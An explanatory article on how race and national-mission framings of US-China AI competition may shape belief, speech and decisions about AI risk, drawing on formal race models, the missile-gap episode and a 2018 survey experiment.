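# Race and patriotic framing of advanced AI and its effect on discussion of risk

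## What the race and national-mission framings are

Politicians, company executives and researchers in the United States often describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a race against China or a national mission. On 21 May 2026, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony, saying that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). According to Lawfare, the order would have set up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before their release. Trump signed a version of it on 2 June (Fortune, 2026). Critics say this framing crowds out careful thought about AI's dangers, including misuse and the loss of human control over very capable systems. Its defenders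 answer that the competition is real and that losing it is also a danger.

### Frames

In communication research, to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" (Entman 1993, *Framing*), that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame typically includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In Entman's example, the cold war frame in American news, the problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgement was that this was atheistic aggression, and the remedy was US support for the other side.

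Talk of an AI race fits this template well. The problem is that another country may develop advanced AI first. The causes are the rival's ambition and whatever slows developers at home. The moral judgement concerns whose values will prevail. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying of the winning nation that "the values of that nation will dominate AI". The usual remedy is to develop AI faster.

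A frame can have an effect without containing anything false. Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between a safe and a risky programme against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Seventy-two per cent chose the safe programme when the researchers described it as saving 200 people, compared with 22 per cent when they described it as letting 400 die.

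Race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. At a July 2025 event titled "Winning the AI Race", Trump said that the United States had started the race and that "America is going to win it" (Axios, *AI's global race in the dark*, 2025). Fortune (2025) described American flags, patriotic music and videos of giant data centres at the event.

**National-mission framing** describes AI development as a project of the whole nation, like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or the Apollo moon landings. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The recommendation combines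 the national-mission and race framings, which often appear together but are different ideas. In a race, caution gives a rival time to use, whereas a national mission requires only a shared goal and makes cautious people look unwilling to help.

**Team framing** treats a country's developers, officials and citizens as one side, so that criticism counts for or against that side. The clearest use of the word "team" is Chinese and narrower, describing a division of labour among companies that had little to do with critics. In November 2017 China's Ministry of Science and Technology picked Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek as a "national team" for AI, as Guo reported in *AI 'national team' to boost technological development in China*. Meng and Dai, in the South China Morning Post, called the same firms national champions. Each was to build an open platform in one field, such as autonomous driving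 or medical imaging, and by August 2019 the scheme had grown to 15 platforms, according to DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance*.

American speakers seem to use the word "team" much less than "race", though this is an impression, not a count, and they express the team attitude in other words. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest, in remarks carried by the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, used language closer to sports when he dismissed a "loser attitude" about selling chips in China, in an April 2026 interview that Futurism covered. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic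 over safety terms, announcing that the military would move to a "better and more patriotic service". Duffy's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* describes the dispute, and Public Notice, a newsletter hostile to the administration, printed Hegseth's statement.

Team framing supports the argument that calling for caution helps the rival country (the loyalty argument). Senator Bernie Sanders faced this argument in 2026 after he appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules. Doug Kelly, head of the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said that China was running a propaganda push against American data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports the exchange.

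### What there is to win

The prize in many versions of the race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, AI that matches the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people, and they suggest the gap may be as large as the one between people and frogs or fieldmice.

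Some participants believe that getting there first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The usual explanation for how a lead of a few months could grow that large is a feedback loop. AI systems help to design better algorithms, chips and AI systems, which then do the same work faster, so whoever enters the loop first pulls away from everyone else. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously but also report doubts about it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed rival could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think that spies would pass the secrets to rivals before the lead was worth much.

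People who agree that there is a race can still differ widely over how much caution is reasonable, depending on what they think winning means. If first place means permanent dominance, second place is worth almost nothing, and six months of extra safety testing could mean losing everything. If AI is more like electricity, a general-purpose technology that many countries adopt at different speeds, the same testing means losing roughly six months of some benefits.

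### From 2017 to late 2026

American fear of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, according to Transformer, an AI policy publication. Its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, and the article argues against the race story, so its dates are safer to rely on than its interpretation of motives. In July 2017 China's State Council issued a plan to keep pace with the leading technology by 2020, achieve breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030, as summarised in South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’*.

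In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Transformer reports that key officials then grew more concerned about AGI, and that the idea of a decisive strategic advantage spread in Washington. The proposal for an AGI "Manhattan Project" followed in 2024.

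The Trump administration kept the race framing but changed the policy and what it meant by winning. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and he soon signed his own on the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", a phrase quoted in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for that dominance. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and in May 2025 he cited the race as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The race framing has thus been used to justify both withholding chips and exporting them.

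By September 2026, some leaders of American AI companies wanted to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should do so to let safety measures catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Trump replied a day later that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Congress was divided, and Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant safety legislation or global cooperation looked unlikely before a major incident.

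Two camps appear throughout this history. Accelerationists believe AI should be developed as fast as possible with few restrictions. An online movement that holds this view is called effective accelerationism, or "e/acc". Safety advocates believe advanced AI could cause catastrophe, so governments and companies should constrain its development. People in the same camp can hold different views of China, and a safety advocate may also want the United States to stay ahead. The two camps don't cover the whole debate. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites an analysis of news coverage that identified four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate harms to society, and a balance of risks.

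### Three routes to the assessment of risk

Describing AI development as a race might change what people believe about AI's risks, what they say about them, or what they decide to do about them. A study can find one of these effects without the others.

Through the *belief* route, framing changes how large people think a risk is. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ABC News. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead.

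Through the *speech* route, the framing makes raising a risk more likely to draw criticism. In the same remarks, Trump attributed the warnings to "negative forces" who "shouldn't be bringing it up". Sacks had warned in January that too much "pessimism" could lose America the race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). Speakers can adapt to such pressure without falling silent, and Tech Brew (2025) noticed that even AI safety groups tended to put their arguments in national-security terms. Entman gives an older example of how the pressure sustains itself. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites argued over whether to fight Iraq at once or try sanctions first. They did not debate negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news. It therefore gained few supporters, and no politician felt any need to discuss it.

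The *decision* route changes how much weight people give a risk relative to other aims. Someone may think a danger is as large as before, and say so freely, but still rank it lower. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted in September 2026 that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures", but insisted that the country must not "lose our edge" to China. A year earlier, Cruz had argued more bluntly that beating China must take priority over efforts to regulate AI safety. Survey research has long found this kind of shift in priorities on other subjects. Entman cites work in which most people backed the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and most backed mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

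These quotations illustrate what each effect would look like if it occurred, but none of them shows that the framing influenced the speaker. Trump may have thought the warnings overblown for reasons unrelated to China, and Cruz may dislike regulation anyway and find the race a convenient argument against it.

Some effects of these framings would be reasonable. If a hostile government really could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a sensible official should treat delay as more harmful, and could have good reason to decide differently. It is harder to defend a lower estimate of the risk that an American system will escape control. A rival's progress does not by itself reduce that risk, and haste might increase it. One could reply that the risk depends on who builds the system, and Trump did say that winning would help to address the dangers. But this reply depends on American developers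 being more careful than Chinese ones, which needs its own support.

### Why the race and the talk need different evidence

Whether there is an AI race depends on what governments and companies intend and do. The relevant evidence is plans, budgets, chips, the direction of research and the gap between the best systems. How race talk affects the people who hear it is a separate question. To answer it, researchers need to compare similar people with and without the framing, or study a decision in which they can separate the framing from the other motives. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh 2018, dated November 2017) distinguished the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race.

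Whether a race exists and whether talk of one changes minds are separate questions. Legislators could drop a safety law for fear of losing a race that doesn't exist, or be unmoved by talk of a real one. A critic who proves that Chinese planners care mostly about factories and hospitals therefore still has to show that the framing distorts debate in Washington, and proof of that distortion would not show that China is standing still.

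Even a careful count of race language in speeches doesn't show how much that language influences audiences. Entman located frames in four places (the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture) and warned that finding a frame in a text "does not guarantee" its influence on what the audience thinks. Readers bring their own ideas, which may be stronger.

The two questions are connected because talk of a race may help to start one. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking it. Contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, likewise argue that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling. If they are right, evidence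 of a race today would not show that the people who announced one in 2017 were right at the time. Testing the idea would require evidence about timing, particularly whether Chinese officials changed their plans in response to American statements or to American actions, such as cutting off the supply of chips.

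## What formal models and political theory predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University, models how much safety a team would give up to finish first in a race to build AI. It appeared four years before Americans began to fear losing such a race to China. The model doesn't include politicians or speeches, but talk of a race could plausibly change two of its variables: how bad each side thinks the other's victory would be, and how far ahead the leader believes it is.

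### The race model

In one formal model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

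In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that builds a safe AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0, whoever caused it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 finds a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe AI.

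Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, because its payoff from winning is *s*. The danger is that the second team will drop its own precautions and overtake. To do that it needs a safety level below *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − *D* to it. Accepting second place is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's safe AI. The second team therefore overtakes only if

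*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can raise its safety to at most *s* = min(1, *D*/*e*), the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without showing the algebra.

Take a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5. A leader that chose a safety level of 0.8 would lose, because the second team could overtake with safety just under 0.5, and it prefers that to the 0.4 it would get by staying behind. At 0.6 both options are worth 0.3 to the second team, so the leader stops there and runs a 40 per cent risk of disaster. The formula gives these risks for other values:

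| Enmity | Risk of disaster with a lead of 0.3 | Risk of disaster with a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 70% | 90% |

The technology is the same in every row.

Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over all possible leads by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that ability mostly decides the race and taking fewer precautions gains a team little. When µ is close to 0, the teams take no precautions. With µ and enmity both at 1, their formulas give an average risk of 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

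Their most surprising result is that the risk for two teams falls from 67 to 50 per cent if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They call this an information hazard, a case in which people would be better off not knowing.

### What talk of a race could change

Patriotic language might raise enmity, because casting China as a villain encourages listeners to see a safe Chinese success as close to a disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Taken literally, the slogan implies an enmity above 1, outside the range that Armstrong and colleagues studied. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he considered the chance that the first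 atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

The national-mission framing could lower or raise the risk. A single national project would merge competing American laboratories, and in the model fewer teams usually means less risk. With the values above, going from five teams to two cuts the average risk from 83 to 67 per cent. But the project might also increase enmity towards the remaining foreign team, which would raise the risk.

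None of this shows that speeches change the enmity of the people who decide how much testing to do. Answering that requires experiments, such as a laboratory race run in 2026.

Alarm about a rival could also make the lead seem smaller than it is. Suppose the true lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, but both sides believe the lead is only 0.1. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins easily, with an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If it knew the true lead, it could win with a 40 per cent risk. This example extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues, who compared knowledge with ignorance but did not study false beliefs. Their warning about information is therefore compatible with the idea that correcting a false alarm makes a race safer.

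### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a real case of a badly mistaken belief about a lead. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States.

Late that year the CIA projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and Air Force intelligence projected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. By the end of 1960 the Soviet Union had deployed two. The United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

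Official estimates took another year to catch up. The September 1961 intelligence estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The previous figure had been 50 to 100, which a memorandum published by the State Department conceded was "probably too high". The Air Force dissented even from the new estimate and held out for about 50. (The former Pentagon adviser Daniel Ellsberg later wrote that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four Soviet missiles. The declassified text gives the wider range.)

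Several groups stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missiles. The Air Force benefited from a large Soviet threat, and John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was whether Americans believed it. The Arms Control Association points out that analysts also made a lopsided comparison between the number of missiles the Soviet Union *could* build and the number the United States *planned* to build.

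Self-interest and overheated language do not fully explain the mistake. In the CIA historical study *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird call the early estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Soviet secrecy left American analysts with little evidence, and the Soviet missile tests really had succeeded. The US government still started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once.

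The episode matches only half of the race model. It shows that a country can be ahead while its leaders believe it is behind, and that this belief can speed up weapons building. It is much weaker evidence that the belief made anyone cut safety precautions. The closest example comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), which argues that the rush hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

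Leads in AI may be even easier to misjudge. Satellites can photograph launch pads but not an AI system's abilities, and the Bulletin article cites the engineer Missy Cummings's point that a country can fake AI progress fairly easily. A rival might then spend heavily to match abilities that don't exist.

### What the race model leaves out

The percentages above are not forecasts. Some of the simplifications probably make the race look more dangerous than it would be, and others less.

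*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts every competitor equally. This assumption fits human extinction, but it fits much less well when a failure mainly harms the country responsible. The leader would then have an extra reason to be careful.

The model also assumes that laboratories don't share safety methods and that safety work always slows development. But one laboratory can publish a method that others adopt, and customers may prefer a product that behaves as intended. Rendall and colleagues give a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so rival states have reason to share safety methods that work.

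The model treats the race as a single move, so a team has no time to have an accident, get caught or change its mind. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a later model of a race for AI supremacy that includes the risk of setbacks and of being reprimanded for unsafe behaviour. The outcome then depends crucially on how long it takes to reach supremacy. The political claims "the race will be decided in two years" and "the race will last for decades" therefore have different implications for safety, even if a speaker uses both to ask for the same thing.

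The model also has no treaty and no government that could impose a minimum safety level on everyone. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge, and that coordination might let them escape the equilibrium altogether. The leader takes more risk when enmity is greater or when it believes its lead is smaller, and the simplifications don't change the direction of either effect.

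### Whether a country should race at all

Every team in the Oxford model is already racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether a state should enter a race to superintelligence at all. They grant what supporters of racing usually assume, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that racing is a mistake even under these assumptions.

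Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma, a game in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Many people instead think of an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

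With these payoffs, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (10 rather than 2) and to race if its rival races (1 rather than 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, *p* would have to be above 1/2.

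The argument depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If that number were 12, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and each side would race. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons for keeping it low:

- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project is finished.
- An advantage is only likely to be decisive if AI improves extremely fast, and this is also when its developers would have the least time to learn to control it.
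- Whoever controlled the finished system would have overwhelming power at home, which could end the democracy that the project was meant to defend.

These reasons are serious, but a government that believes it can manage all three dangers will assign that outcome a higher payoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a much gloomier result. In standard investment theory, it is better to wait when a mistake would be very damaging. But when the winner gains a large enough advantage, the players in this model race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". One explanation is that the catastrophe is shared. If the rival is going to build the system anyway, a country that holds back still suffers when the system fails, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice between racing and waiting.

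Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a sensible government could decide to build a superintelligence it considers dangerous. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. They also see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't, and they regard Chinese dominance as equally bad. They will go ahead, because waiting seems riskier. But if they put the chance of a Chinese project at 5 per cent, they will wait. Race framing that raised this estimate from 5 to 20 per cent would reverse the decision without changing their view of AI's dangers.

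A treaty could lower the estimate if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating tend to expose other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman adopt this account and accept that it rules out a treaty on AI in general. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence. They think imperfect checks would be enough because both sides have so much to lose, and they expect superintelligence to need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that more efficient algorithms could weaken this argument. Rendall and colleagues expect such improvements eventually to make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware.

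### How talk might start a race, or close down debate

In a trust dilemma, talk of a race can cause one. If American officials announce that they are racing, Chinese officials have reason to lower their estimate of the chance that the United States will hold back. If that estimate falls low enough, racing becomes China's better choice too, and the Americans can then cite China's programme as proof that they were right. This can happen even if neither side is lying or irrational. Rendall and colleagues warn against provoking China for this reason.

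The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and others urged the United States to build one because they feared Nazi Germany would build one first. By June 1942, Hitler had decided against a full-scale effort. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article accepts that the scientists were right to press ahead given what they knew. It adds that without the American project, Soviet spies would have had no American secrets to steal, and the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly.

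Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the race narrative from an actual race. The dangers they named include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including competition among companies for a small pool of researchers and China's announcement of its national goals. Winning has its own dangers, even if the race was safe and peaceful, because it would leave one government or company with extraordinary power. A person could reasonably worry about the rhetoric, the race or the victory without worrying about the other two.

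Other writers have made the claim about rhetoric more strongly. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the "AI arms race" narrative gets the risks of AI wrong and creates significant new ones. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely. This prediction is plausible, but neither work tested it by comparing people who had heard the narrative with people who hadn't.

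Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other international relations scholars developed in the 1990s, offers one explanation of how patriotic rhetoric could restrict discussion of AI risk. Securitising an issue means presenting it as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified and ordinary debate seems out of place. If an audience accepts that losing the AI race would mean the end of American freedom, a proposal for six months of hearings starts to sound irresponsible. Critics then have to defend the delay before anyone discusses the risk. Secrecy can have a similar effect. During the missile gap controversy, officials sidelined the doubts of the Army and Navy and kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years.

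Safety advocates have also tried to securitise AI. In 2023 many leading researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The political scientist Nathan Sears found it puzzling that great powers so often fail to treat threats to all humanity as security threats, given that no nation can survive human extinction. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government may think removing the shared threat would expose it to a more likely one from its rival. On this view, the race framing can succeed by keeping officials' attention on China, even if it doesn't persuade them that AI is safe.

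The theory describes this process better than it predicts when it will happen. Politicians call many things threats to survival, and audiences are often indifferent. When a government does take exceptional measures, it may have had other reasons for them.

### The case for a lead

The race model also supports an argument for staying ahead, because a close race is more dangerous. With enmity at 0.5, widening the lead from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 40 per cent to zero. People who want AI developers to be careful therefore have a reason to want the more careful country well ahead and to support measures that might keep it there, such as export controls.

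Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He argued that the United States could use part of its lead to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) when AI was improving fastest. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Without a lead, it would have much less time for alignment.

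Treating AI as a matter of national security could also help in more practical ways. Theft of a model can quickly erase a lead, so officials who see advanced models as strategic assets have good reason to demand better protection for them. They also have reason to test what hostile actors could do with a model before a company releases it. Neither measure depends on a belief in superintelligence, and politicians may be more willing to support both out of concern about China than out of concern about rogue AI.

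In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further and argues that faster development could make the world more stable. She sees the greater danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when no government knows how close its rivals are and each may miscalculate. Moving through that period quickly would leave less time for mistakes. Rendall and colleagues instead expect rapid progress to make the balance of power harder to judge, so that two countries could go to war each believing it would win. They also fear that governments would have less time to think in a crisis. Who is right depends on whether the arrival of AGI would reduce or increase the uncertainty, and there is no precedent to check.

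Rendall and colleagues raise several objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States might lose the race it had encouraged, or China might attack before the American project was complete. If neither happened, the United States would still have to force China to accept its safety rules, or disarm it, without intolerable consequences. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home. Finally, the plan needs a government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, whereas the Trump administration, they argue, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. A different president could remove this last objection, but not the others.

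*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reaches a similar conclusion on grounds of national self-interest alone. (Both also worked on the paper with Rendall, so the two works are hardly independent.) They define racing narrowly, as when a country's actions in AI are driven mainly by the goal of speeding up its own development to reach AGI before others. Such a country will avoid rules that slow its own developers and try to slow those of other countries. They argue that racing is unwise even for someone who accepts much of the racers' view of the world. The harms that Rendall and colleagues take from their work include less time and fewer resources for alignment research, and more secrecy.

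Under this definition, a country can compete without racing. It could restrict chip exports, guard its models and fund research while still requiring safety tests at home. Katzke and Futerman similarly say that the United States can keep a general technological advantage over China without rushing to build superintelligence. Much of the case for a lead therefore still holds despite their criticism, as long as the lead doesn't require such a rush.

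The formula *s* = *D*/*e* also shows that the effect of such a policy on safety depends on how much it raises enmity. If export controls widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 but the resentment they caused raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.6. Any further rise in enmity would increase the risk despite the wider lead.

A further problem is that a leader may not use its lead for safety. In the model, the leader puts all of its spare lead into precautions because it has no other use for it. A real company can use the same months to release a stronger product, and a real government can use them to extend its advantage. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires someone to decide that the lead is large enough and order a slowdown. Officials who have told the public for years that slowing down means losing may find that order very hard to give.

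## What controlled experiments find

Talk of beating China can raise enmity, or make a lead look smaller, only if it changes listeners' minds. Few researchers have tested this by showing a randomly chosen group a message about racing China on AI. The most direct test, from 2018, found little evidence that a patriotic message sways people. It took place before ChatGPT and before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

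### A patriotic message and two warnings

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the experiment as part of a survey of American attitudes to AI, which they published in January 2019 through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based at Oxford. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the main results. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 who together resembled American adults in age, gender, race and education. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which leaves less room to search the data for a striking result.

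Every respondent first read that, according to "leading analysts", an AI arms race was beginning. The United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. The control group read nothing more. The other three groups each read one further message:

- The nationalist message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI and stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who wrote that "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project" had put that country on a path to getting there first.
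- The arms-race warning described how both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they did not fully understand or control, with accidents that could involve nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's view that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning about accidents but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and added that researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

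Respondents then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The results below come from the answers in GovAI's *Appendix B*. The averages count each "don't know" as the overall average, as Zhang and Dafoe did.

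| Message | More military AI: average | Agree | Disagree | Cooperate with China: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.61 | 49% | 14% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 0.54 | 48% | 17% | 0.46 |
| Arms-race warning | 0.45 | 46% | 20% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 0.60 | 50% | 13% | 0.60 |

The nationalist message did not raise support for military AI. Support for both military AI and cooperation fell slightly, but neither change is large enough to distinguish from chance, since the published counts imply a margin of error of roughly 0.15 points either way. A modest drop in support for cooperation could still be real, but a large rise in support for military AI would have shown up in the results.

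The arms-race warning had a detectable effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent, which is the relative fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by six. The relative fall also depends on where the scale puts its zero. If the same answers had been numbered from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of less than 5 per cent.

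The effect was about 0.17 points on a scale spanning four points. That is slightly more than the margin of error, but there were six comparisons (three messages by two statements), and one result of this size could occur by chance.

The common-humanity message makes the effect harder to explain. Its paragraph about uncontrolled weapons and nuclear accidents was identical to the one in the arms-race warning, and only the closing quotation differed, yet support for military AI barely changed. Perhaps Musk's mention of world war alarmed people more than Hawking's general worry, or Hawking's hopeful ending offset the alarm. The difference between the two groups may also be partly due to chance.

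A bigger limitation is that the control group had also just read about an arms race, so the experiment can't compare race framing with no race framing. It shows what a patriotic paragraph adds after people have read that a race is under way, and that introduction may already have had most of its effect. The arms-race warning also accepted that there was a race, and its readers became less keen on military AI. In Entman's terms, all the messages presented the same problem but different remedies. Talk of a race may therefore discourage caution less than talk of a race that the country must win, although the nationalist message, which came closest to the latter, had no clear effect.

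Respondents did not treat strength and cooperation as opposites. The correlation between their answers to the two statements was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other and 0 would mean no relationship. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.12 among people who had read the arms-race warning and −0.03 among those who had read the nationalist message. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning the public about an arms race has to explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely.

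This fits poorly with the loyalty argument, which assumes that a gain for caution is a gain for China. Many respondents apparently wanted to compete and cooperate at once, and the patriotic message did not change that. However, surveys tend to attract people who agree with whatever statement they see, which raises the correlation and could hide a real conflict between the two positions.

The experiment mainly tests the decision route, since both statements are about policy. After respondents read the messages, Zhang and Dafoe did not ask them how likely they thought an accident was, so the results provide little evidence about the belief route. The experiment also did not test the speech route, because nobody had to defend cooperation with China to colleagues or voters. The respondents were members of the public, who may react quite differently from officials or AI researchers.

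In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked a random half of respondents to rate American AI research against that of other industrialised countries, and the other half to rate China's. About 46 per cent rated the United States above average or best in the world, while 53 per cent said the same of China. The average ratings differed by only 0.08 points on a scale from 0 to 3, though the difference was statistically significant. Yet the United States was ahead on the measures GovAI cited, with 42 per cent of the world's AI companies to China's 23 per cent.

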